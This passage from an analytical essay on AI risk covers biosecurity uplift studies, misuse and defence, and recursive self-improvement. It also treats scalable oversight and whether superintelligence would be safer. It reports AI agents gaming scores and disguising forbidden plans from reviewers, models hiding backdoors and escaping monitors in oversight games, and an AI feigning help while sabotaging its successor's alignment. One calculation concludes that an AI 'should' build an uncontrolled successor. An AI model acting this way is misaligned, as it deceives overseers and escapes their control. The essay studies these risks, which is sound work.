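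Bostrom doubts that making people less violent would help much. He estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would use such a weapon, might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require. Suppose the number needed to devastate civilisation could be anywhere from one to 100,000, with each of the five tenfold steps equally likely. Halving the number of attackers lowers it by only 0.3 of a step, so it has about a 6% chance of bringing the number below what is needed. By the same reasoning, if AI lets ten times as many people build the weapon, the number of attackers rises by a whole step, which adds about 20 percentage points to the chance of devastation.

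Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. Hanson is more sceptical. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he notes that many people in technology believe small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, hacking and other means, but says nobody has shown him a data series showing this trend. He also worries that policies designed for extreme and very unlikely cases may turn out badly.

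The lack of a trend is a fair objection to the claim that the world is already becoming more vulnerable. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's argument, because a black ball could arrive without any trend leading up to it, as easy nukes would have in the 1930s. But this also means past experience can't show how likely a black ball is. Evidence about AI has to come from testing whether it helps people do dangerous things.

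### Designing a weapon and making it

Most public tests of this kind concern biology. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes that AI already helps people with dangerous biology, but mainly with work on a computer. In one test of specialised laboratory troubleshooting, the best model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas. But no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with a laboratory confirming that the pathogen works.

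AI can also help beginners with the computer work. In a study by Chan and colleagues, people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments spent up to 13 hours on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and that they beat the experts on several of the tests. But the AI models often did even better alone, so the beginners probably didn't get all the help the models could give. A system that needed less human direction might therefore be more dangerous than these results suggest.

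The best evidence about physical laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks, which together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

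The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all the participants. They also got further through the procedures, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have hindered people somewhat or helped them a lot.

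Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which may help explain why the AI's help was limited. Perhaps watching somebody handle equipment teaches more than reading instructions. The models also often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, which a beginner may not notice. People who used AI more did no better at the one task where the researchers could test this.

The trial can't show that AI is harmless. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of people without AI to finish the core tasks and 40% of those with it. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials in secret,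 as a real attacker would. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers.

Later systems may remove the need for manual skill. Chan and colleagues describe AI that directs laboratory robots, including one system that grew cells about as well as people do by hand. They also cite an argument that people overstate the importance of hands-on skill. If robots become cheap and widely available, a beginner's lack of manual skill will no longer protect others from an attack.

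AI may also be more dangerous in the hands of experts than beginners, so a trial of novices tests only part of the risk. Chan and colleagues think lone attackers gain mainly information and troubleshooting, whereas an organised group can pool its members' skills and equipment to act on what it learns. States gain proportionally less because they can already do so much, but a small improvement to a large weapons programme might matter more than a large improvement to an amateur's. Laboratory insiders are also a danger because they can bypass many of the usual checks.

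AI seems to help attackers with design before it helps them with production. Defenders gain from better design too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used AI models of proteins to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up the development of vaccines. But an attacker may need to succeed at production only once, while defenders may have to make enough vaccine for billions of people.

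### Access and defence

A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how people use it and cut off anyone who misuses it. The company loses this control if it lets people download the model. The lag between the best models and equally capable downloadable ones therefore gives defenders time to prepare.

The delay before free models catch up with the leading companies' models may give defenders enough time to prepare for one weapon but not for another. Suppose a few companies' models gain a dangerous skill and free models match them a year later. If the skill is finding flaws in software, and defenders can find and repair the worst flaws within six months, they will be ready. If it is designing diseases, and governments need five years to equip buildings to stop infections from spreading through the air, people will be exposed for four years.

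Specialised biological tools may have no such lag. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. It found no link between how dangerous a tool's abilities were and how hard the tool was to obtain.

Developers can try to remove dangerous abilities before releasing a model. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect people from the genetic sequences they trained it on. Other researchers then trained the model further on data from such viruses, which gave it a modest ability to do the kind of work its developers had wanted to prevent. Removing the data probably makes misuse require more skill and effort, but a determined group can restore at least some of the missing ability.

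DNA suppliers provide another line of defence, because a design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it. Many of them screen orders for known hazards. Chan and colleagues warn that AI is straining this screening, since it can produce designs that look unfamiliar. Better screening would help if all the important suppliers used it. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a machine to do it.

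Defenders have a better chance in cybersecurity. They can search their own software before releasing it, and a single repair can protect millions of machines. Automatic checks can also work quickly, as they did against Mythos 5's malicious package. But many organisations repair their systems slowly, and some never notice an intruder.

AI can now also sometimes complete long cyberattacks, at least in simulations. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, AI completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, and later in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the later result was a real improvement.

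New defences can make an attack more likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of a country that develops effective missile defence. It could launch a nuclear attack without fear of retaliation, and a rival that saw this coming might feel pressure to strike first. Bostrom calls this a "safe first strike". The danger doesn't depend on what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few actors who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, because ordinary governments would have a reason to attack.

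Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives before the weapon or soon after it. This doesn't help if the protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if no protection is possible. He says a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the weapon and closes when people can afford to prevent unacceptable damage. If no defence is possible and nobody loses the ability to make the weapon, the vulnerability stays open permanently.

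The intermediate range would be especially dangerous if moderately superhuman AI opened several such vulnerabilities and only superintelligence could close them. The evidence so far doesn't show whether that would happen. Defenders have more money than most attackers and usually get the best models first, but they often need years to put a new protection in place.

### Dangers that arrive too early

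MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some dangers will arrive before there is an aligned superintelligence to deal with them. They are answering the objection that, even if all this is true, people should work only on alignment and needn't prepare for misuse. On that view, misuse won't matter if superintelligence is misaligned, because it will take over, and an aligned superintelligence can solve the problem.

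MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI systems companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because running costs fall tenfold and computing hardware grows 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If these trends continue until AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will then grow extremely fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that a century's worth of technological progress would follow within a decade.

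People's ability to make decisions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 running ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that they would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

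MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such an acceleration to raise the hazard rate significantly for many years. They mention new diseases, much larger nuclear arsenals, and swarms of insect-sized drones. They estimate that one deadly drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, and say that such swarms currently cost much less to build than to defend against.

They are probably right that people can't leave every problem to superintelligence, because some weapons may take less intelligence to design than their remedies. Their timetable is less certain. Even many new ideas won't produce new weapons quickly if building and testing them remains slow, and their tenfold allowance for this is a rough guess. Hong and colleagues' trial shows that help with ideas can fall far short of physical results, although it tested beginners rather than experts with automated factories.

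The order in which technologies arrive also matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse think nanotechnology will probably come late in the acceleration, so they see limited value in preparing for it now. In his 1999 plan, Yudkowsky assumed the opposite and feared that nanotechnological weapons would arrive before any transhuman could prevent a war.

Their clearest example of an early danger is a small group seizing power with the help of AI "at some intermediate level of capabilities". Today, even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. AI that reliably obeyed one person could replace them. The new rulers would then control whatever superintelligence came later, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power.

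MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arrive before the danger of AI taking over by itself, since a takeover is easier with help from people who already have power. That seems plausible if the AI wants to obey those people. But if it is misaligned, people plotting a takeover would be giving it weapons and authority that it would otherwise have to acquire on its own, so the two dangers could arrive together.

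### Whether superintelligence would end the danger

Superintelligence might end the danger of misuse by making defence easy. It could invent treatments that work against any new disease or write software without exploitable flaws. People would then be safe without being watched or controlled. However, some weapons may have no defence. Bostrom suggests that this may be true of nuclear weapons, and it would be true of the easily made ones he imagines.

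Bostrom sees only one general solution to a weapon that anyone can make and nobody can defend against, which is to catch people before they use it. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. If the system cost about $140 a year per person, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1% of the world's output.

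The system would have to be extremely accurate. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter and the system catches all of them, it could flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000 without exceeding that ratio. A superintelligence would probably understand people's intentions better than a moderately superhuman AI, so it could stop more attacks with fewer false accusations.

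Surveillance at home would not stop governments from attacking one another. Bostrom thinks preventing those attacks would require an authority able to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. He adds that a single dominant superpower would be enough for this particular problem.

Such a remedy is itself dangerous. Bostrom acknowledges that total surveillance could help despots prevent rebellion, and that a bad world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Superintelligence could make both problems worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a regime could copy its values into AI supporters whose loyalty never wavers, and so might last far longer than any human dictatorship.

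Technical safeguards could reduce the danger. Bostrom suggests designing the surveillance so that it operates only with permission from several independent parties and shows officials only what they need. But a ruler who controlled all the soldiers and all the most capable AI could remove these safeguards.

Whether it is worth risking tyranny to prevent misuse depends on how long each danger lasts. If misuse has a 1% chance of devastating civilisation each year, the chance over fifty years is about 39%. Someone might accept a one-time 20% risk of tyranny to avoid that. But humanity might recover from a disaster that killed 15% of people, while a tyranny that used superintelligence might never end. For anyone who cares mainly about the distant future, the tyranny could easily be the greater danger.

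MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want powerful groups to agree to share control before anyone knows which of them will have it. The United States and China, for example, could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it develops superintelligence first. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one country has superintelligence, it will no longer have a reason to make the promise.

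## Whether such systems can make their successors safe

An AI that outperforms people at research can also do research on AI. It might build a more intelligent successor before anyone, the AI included, can control that successor's goals. Or it might finish the safety research that people could not have finished in time. Which happens depends largely on whether a system can judge and shape one more capable than itself.

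*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) strictly defines recursive self-improvement as a sequence of AI systems in which each helps build a successor that is better at improving AI. The successor must need less effort for a similar gain or achieve more with the same resources. Building one better model with an AI's help doesn't meet this definition. For the sequence to be safe, each system must also pass on the goals people intended.

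### A chain of successors

Suppose people have tested system A thoroughly and trust it. A helps them train and test B, which is more capable, and B then helps with C. People can no longer judge C for themselves, so they trust C because B approved it, and they trust B because A approved it. If A mistakenly approves B when B has the wrong goals, a misaligned system will be judging C.

If each step preserves the intended goals with probability 0.95, ten steps preserve them with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60, and twenty steps with probability of about 0.36. A procedure that seems reliable at every step can therefore be unreliable overall.

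The example assumes that errors at different steps are independent, that nobody corrects them, and that every step is equally hard. Correction makes a large difference. If testers catch half of the failures and retrain until a system passes, each step succeeds about 97.4% of the time and ten steps succeed about 77% of the time. The chain might also become more reliable, because each new judge is better than the last. If the chance of failure starts at 5% and halves at every step, even an endless chain succeeds about 90% of the time. But if new minds become harder to judge faster than their judges improve, the later steps will be the weakest.

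Dependence between steps can help or hurt. Suppose every step uses the same method, which has a 95% chance of always working and a 5% chance of never working. Each step still has a 95% chance of success, but so does the whole chain, because the steps succeed or fail together. But if the method doesn't work, no later step will reveal the failure.

The example also treats goals as either preserved or lost. Small changes might be harmless, or they might add up until the tenth system has goals nobody would have accepted at the start. A chain that preserves goals well also preserves bad ones, so if A is secretly misaligned and skilled at this work, it can pass its own goals on to B.

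### How well a weaker mind can oversee a stronger one

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. The paper *Confirmation bias* (2025) traces one version of this approach to 2018, when Jan Leike and colleagues proposed training models to predict human preferences and using those models' feedback to train more powerful models, which would then help train their own successors.

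In an encouraging early experiment, people who could chat with an unreliable AI model did much better on difficult tasks than the model did alone or than they did without it (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*). But a model that makes mistakes is easier to supervise than one that tries to mislead its supervisor.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested AI models that were trying to mislead, using four games in which a "Houdini" tries to get past a "Guard". In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

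The researchers gave each model separate Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, for playing Guard and for playing Houdini. On this scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win ten games out of eleven. They compared these ratings with a general rating of each model's ability, taken from a website where people vote on models' answers.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how often an overseer (the "Guard") would succeed against a system (the "Houdini") whose general Elo rating is 400 points higher. The estimated success rates were 9.4% for Wargames, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for Debate, and success generally fell as the gap grew. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

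These estimates already allow for a chain. Engels and colleagues calculated what would happen if people divided the gap into smaller steps and each successfully overseen Houdini became the next Guard. For example, suppose the Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over an equally capable Houdini, each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game, and the final Houdini is 800 points more capable than the first Guard. A single step then succeeds 9% of the time, two steps of 400 points succeed 25% of the time, and four steps of 200 points succeed 33% of the time. Ten steps succeed only 23% of the time, because each step is easier but there are more chances to fail.

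If the Guard has no such advantage, the best plan is to cross the gap in a single step. So smaller steps help only if overseeing an equal is already easier than deceiving one. Reaching the 95% in the ten-step example would take an advantage of about 510 points in the game at every step.

The games give some grounds for hope. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, while more capable Houdinis gained little or nothing. Backdoor Code was more worrying, because ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard. Stronger models produced working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no harder to spot.

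These percentages don't estimate the risk in a real step. Engels and colleagues told ordinary models to act deceptively rather than testing models with hidden goals of their own. They tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains, and they warn that errors in real chains may depend on one another. Unlike the Guards, a company can also run a new model through thousands of tests, examine its internal workings and retrain it. The study provides better evidence that the size of each step matters than it does about how large a step is safe.

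### Errors that every check misses

An overseer can fail even if nobody is trying to deceive it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute consider a chain in which copies of each AI agent work with people to estimate the probability that the next agent is not scheming. People would start with an agent they know is not scheming and keep the gap between successive agents small enough for the current agent to do the extra research. Bowkis and colleagues leave aside the possibility that an agent sabotages the work, and worry instead that honest research could convince everyone and be wrong.

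Much of the work has no clear standard of success, and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. For instance, researchers cannot safely test whether a very powerful AI would seize power by giving it the chance. They have to test something else, such as its honesty in a harmless experiment, and then judge how well the result predicts whether it would seize power.

They also have to combine the results. Suppose three tests each miss 10% of misaligned systems. If the tests fail independently, only one misaligned system in a thousand passes all three. If they tend to miss the same systems, as many as one in ten could pass. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. Each paper may be sound on its own, but together they may provide much less evidence than ten independent studies would.

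They expect AI to make such errors harder to catch. Training rewards an AI for work that looks right to human reviewers, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

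Science usually recovers from errors like these. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an "aether", an idea physicists abandoned after experiments contradicted it and a better theory replaced it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this process, because they might discover their error only after releasing a misaligned AI.

This argument covers what could go wrong, but not how often it would. It applies more strongly to the step to superintelligence, which offers no second chance, than to earlier steps, because people may survive a mistake about a moderately superhuman system and learn from it. Moderately superhuman systems might therefore be people's last chance to test whether their methods work on minds more capable than their own, although the most serious mistakes with them could still kill millions.

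### Whether an AI would want a successor

People who warn about self-improvement usually assume that an AI will want it. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the standard reason, that greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that the incentives are more complicated. An AI considering building a more capable successor faces the same problem that people face with AI, because the successor might not share its goals and might be strong enough to defeat it. A misaligned AI has particular reason to worry, since its own existence shows that developers can fail to make an AI share their goals.

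Salib argues that an AI might not avoid the problem by editing itself, because the edited version could still end up with different goals and would then want to keep them rather than change itself back. The AI might be able to stop just before its goals shifted, but he doubts it could see the shift coming unless it had solved interpretability, the problem of working out what goes on inside an AI model.

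This reluctance protects people only if the AI understands the risk in time. Salib told Lawfare that self-improvement is less dangerous than the standard story suggests if AI can recognise the risk before it can improve itself. If the ability to improve comes first, the AI may build a successor that neither it nor its makers can control.

The argument also doesn't apply to some kinds of improvement. An AI that gets faster hardware or runs more copies of itself faces much less risk that its goals will change. An AI with a very simple goal may find it easier to pass that goal on to its successor. And some AIs may not care what later systems want. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted a passing score, and a successor with different goals would not have threatened that score. If only some AIs are reluctant to build successors, the first to build them will probably be those that don't care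 what their successors want.

Competition can lead an AI to build a successor even when it has good reason to wait. Suppose an AI gets 0.3 of what it wants by waiting. A successor would get it everything if it shared the AI's goals and nothing otherwise, and the chance that it would share them is only 20%. Building one is therefore worth 0.2, so the AI prefers to wait. Now suppose there is a 60% chance that a rival will build a superintelligence first and leave the AI with nothing. Waiting is then worth only 0.12 (0.4 × 0.3), so the AI should build the successor even though it expects to lose control of it.

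An AI's developers may also give it no choice about helping to build its successor. Companies train AI to help develop better models, and one that refused would probably be retrained or replaced. A reluctant AI might therefore pretend to help while doing poor work, or try to give the new model its own goals. It would be far more useful if the AI said openly that it couldn't make a successor safe, because people would then be warned of the danger by a system well placed to recognize it. They would still have to decide whether to believe the warning and stop.

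### Strong enough to help but too weak to take over

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the hopeful case in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He describes one feedback loop in which more capable AI helps build still more capable AI, and another in which AI that people can safely use helps them make the next systems safe. He wants people to use the safety loop continually, either to outpace the capabilities loop or to restrain it. Carlsmith thinks that if the alignment problem is fairly hard and safety work can't benefit from AI labour as capabilities work does, disaster is likely unless people greatly restrain the growth of capabilities.

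He pays particular attention to a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to help a great deal with safety but not capable enough to take over. Second Thoughts expresses a similar hope for the whole intermediate range. It predicts that much of the critical safety work will happen in that range, as people learn to use general-purpose AI for it and as AI misbehaviour, ideally serious but recoverable, prompts them to act.

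Present AI systems could not overpower humanity, yet they already write software and run experiments for safety researchers. It is much less clear that an AI could do the hardest safety work without being dangerous. An AI that can find the flaw in a subtle argument about a more intelligent mind may also be able to find the flaw in its makers' security. If the two abilities arrive together, no level of capability would be high enough for that work and still too low to be dangerous.

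The width of the useful range of ability also depends on what people do. Better security raises the upper limit, because an AI that could take over if it had free use of the internet might be safe to consult under close supervision. The lower limit falls if researchers can divide hard problems into parts that a weaker system can solve. But a misaligned AI could ruin the research by making a few errors that nobody notices, which probably takes less ability than taking over. For untrustworthy systems, the useful range may therefore end well before they could take over.

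AI may pass quickly through even a wide range of abilities. If the sweet spot covers a tenfold increase in AI's time horizon, crossing it would take about fourteen months at the doubling time of 131 days that METR estimated in January 2026. If AI research then ran twice as fast, it would take about seven. Second Thoughts notes that AI can go from incompetent to highly competent at a task in a single generation, so developers might skip the best part of the range entirely.

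People also have to use the time for safety. In October 2025, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours interviewed Cotra about companies' plans to redirect AI labour towards safety once AI starts to speed up its own development. None of the companies had committed to a particular share. A company that expected a rival to put all its AI labour into capabilities would find it hard to put half of its own into safety.

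A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI for AI safety* complains that it classifies people's worries and positions instead of the real difficulties. The criticism is partly fair, because defining a sweet spot doesn't show where it begins or ends. Carlsmith was cautious when he introduced his next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, writing that "we have a real shot" and that "there are a lot of ways we can fail".

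### What automated researchers have done so far

The most encouraging evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Two of the three work with Anthropic, one through its fellowship programme. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small AI models, including deception, power-seeking and flattery of users' mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each fault at once. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one chip, and shared their results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate check rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

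The agents reduced all ten faults. For each, their top-scoring method also improved the model on a test they had never seen, and the methods the researchers selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents surpassed the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because each person had up to eight hours and no chance to try an idea and revise it, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

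In these experiments a strong model corrected much weaker ones, but in a chain of successors each model would have to correct a stronger one. Chen and colleagues therefore also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had received only part of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an audit of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

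This is a real example of a weaker system helping to align a stronger one, but the gap between them was tiny, with scores of 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Sonnet 5 was working to improve its score on the same audit, so the 65% may overstate how much the model's behaviour improved elsewhere. Chen and colleagues say the result doesn't apply directly to alignment as a whole, because they measured only ten known faults.

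They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by luck. Some agents built training data that imitated the test, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the reported results came from detected cheating. But the model that reviewed the agents' code and confirmed the suspected cases was also Opus 4.8, so it probably shared any blind spots the agents had.

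Agents do much worse when they have no score to improve. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personalities AI models adopt and the other about detecting when a model faces unfamiliar data. The agents again ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

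They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help. This surprised most of the project's collaborators, who had predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors. The agents failed at deciding what was worth doing. They tested good ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too soon, and presented weak negative results as discoveries. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

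AI reviewers also gave the agents many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own review process never accepted either paper. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. These results might mean that AI can already judge research better than it can produce it, which would help an overseer. But the reviewers may have been inclined to reject everything, and two bad papers can't show which explanation is right.

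Two papers are also a small sample. The judges knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They found no significant attempt to misrepresent results.

The two studies fit the concern that Bowkis and colleagues raised. AI can already fix a fault that somebody has defined and can measure, but it is poor at working out which faults matter and what would count as evidence. That weakness should slow capabilities research too, but it may slow safety research more, because a new training method's effect on a test score is easier to measure than its effect on a model's goals. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of leading companies' work depends on open-ended research.

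### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI companies have published several measures of how much AI contributes to their research. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic cites a test in which AI must reproduce published research from the original code and data. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. But Anthropic acknowledges that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up development inside a company.

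The internal measures differ widely, partly because they track different things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collected the first three figures in this table. Anthropic published the fourth in September 2026, and the last is an estimate by the METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at the company.

| What was measured | Who measured it | Result |
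|---|---|---|
| Technical workers' own estimates of their productivity gain | METR | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Productivity gain reported for Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | About 4 times |
| Lines of code added per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic | About 8 times |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Anthropic, with its own models as raters | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February |
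| Speed of AI development at Anthropic compared with earlier years | METR researchers | Very roughly 2 times |

Claude "led" the work under human supervision, and its share of the work doesn't measure how much faster the work went. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. That is compatible with the METR researchers' later estimate, whose range began at about 1.3 times.

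Writing eight times as much code can easily less than double a project's progress. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes that half eight times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review is now the bottleneck at Anthropic. Companies in a hurry will want to shorten that review or hand it to AI, but it is one of the checks that a safe chain of successors relies on.

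Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would speed up without any growth in staff or computing power, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI's algorithms by itself raises the rate of new discoveries by 0.5%, because earlier ideas help but the easy ones are gone. If the improved AI's own research adds another 0.3%, the total is 0.8%, and percentage growth gradually slows. If it adds 0.6%, the total is 1.1%, and growth keeps speeding up. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in 1998 when he predicted snaps and bottlenecks, but Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether the total for AI is above or below 1%.

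They calculate that each additional point on the Epoch index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since AI coding agents arrived is 9%. Their other figures imply that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points, which would make research nearly twice as productive at 15% a point, but only about one and a half times as productive at 9%. If each doubling makes the next one twice as hard to find, 9% isn't enough to keep up.

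The estimate suggests that no self-sustaining acceleration has begun, but it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity. Companies publish almost nothing about how much they spend on running AI for research, which is one of the main quantities in the model. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the 9% has been rising, and they don't rule out an acceleration in the near future. Even full automation wouldn't guarantee one, since the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than AI improved, or a shortage of computing power might limit progress.

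They also consider an acceleration confined to narrow abilities, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising AI systems without improving as much at other valuable work. This would be bad for a chain of successors, because a system could find ways to make its successor more powerful long before it could identify its successor's goals.

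## Whether danger falls again at much higher levels

A chain of successors that nobody can check might end in a superintelligence with unknown goals. Anyone who thinks the intermediate range is the most dangerous has to explain why such a superintelligence would be safer than the systems before it. Better judgement alone would not make it safer, because a superintelligence with excellent judgement and bad goals would pursue those goals without making mistakes. But it might be safer because it had better values, was secure enough not to need to fight people, or rigged its own reward and lost interest in everything else.

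### Whether greater intelligence brings better values

The argument that intelligence improves values needs four premises: moral truths exist, a sufficiently intelligent mind would find them, finding them would move it to act on them, and those truths favour human survival.

If there are no moral truths, a more intelligent mind only gets better at pursuing what it already wants. If there are, but finding them takes something other than intelligence, such as the ability to suffer, a superintelligence might never find them. It might also find them and not act on them, as a person can know that cheating on taxes is wrong and still cheat. Or it might act on them and kill everyone. For example, if the right thing to do were to fill the universe with pleasure, human bodies might be an inefficient way to do it. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky recalls that for all he knew in 1999, morality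 might require the extermination of humanity, and that he saw no virtue in opposing it if so.

If four premises each have an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is only about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A superintelligence could still be benevolent for other reasons, such as good design, but good design would also make a moderately superhuman system more likely to be benevolent.

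Danger peaks in the intermediate range only if the moral truths are also hard to find. If a mind slightly better than the best human philosophers could find them, moderately superhuman systems would be safe as well.

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. A mind could use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

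The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. On his view, learning a moral truth wouldn't change how a machine acts unless it already wanted to be moral. Bostrom welcomes this support but doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a stronger desire might override them, or a very intelligent mind might never form them. A mind might also be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

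Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be intelligent. He could be brilliant at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

Bostrom also suggests that an intelligent mind might lack some faculty needed to grasp moral truths fully. This is harder to believe of a superintelligence, which would presumably understand moral arguments better than the best human philosophers. It is less clear whether that understanding would be enough to motivate it to act morally.

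The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, and Bostrom acknowledges that it doesn't show how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal. So it counts against the claim that every superintelligence must be good, but doesn't show that the ones people build will probably be bad. He thinks a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be easier to build in than human-like values. That is less obvious for today's models, which learn from a huge amount of human writing and may pick up some human values from it. But this applies as much to a moderately superhuman model as to a superintelligent one.

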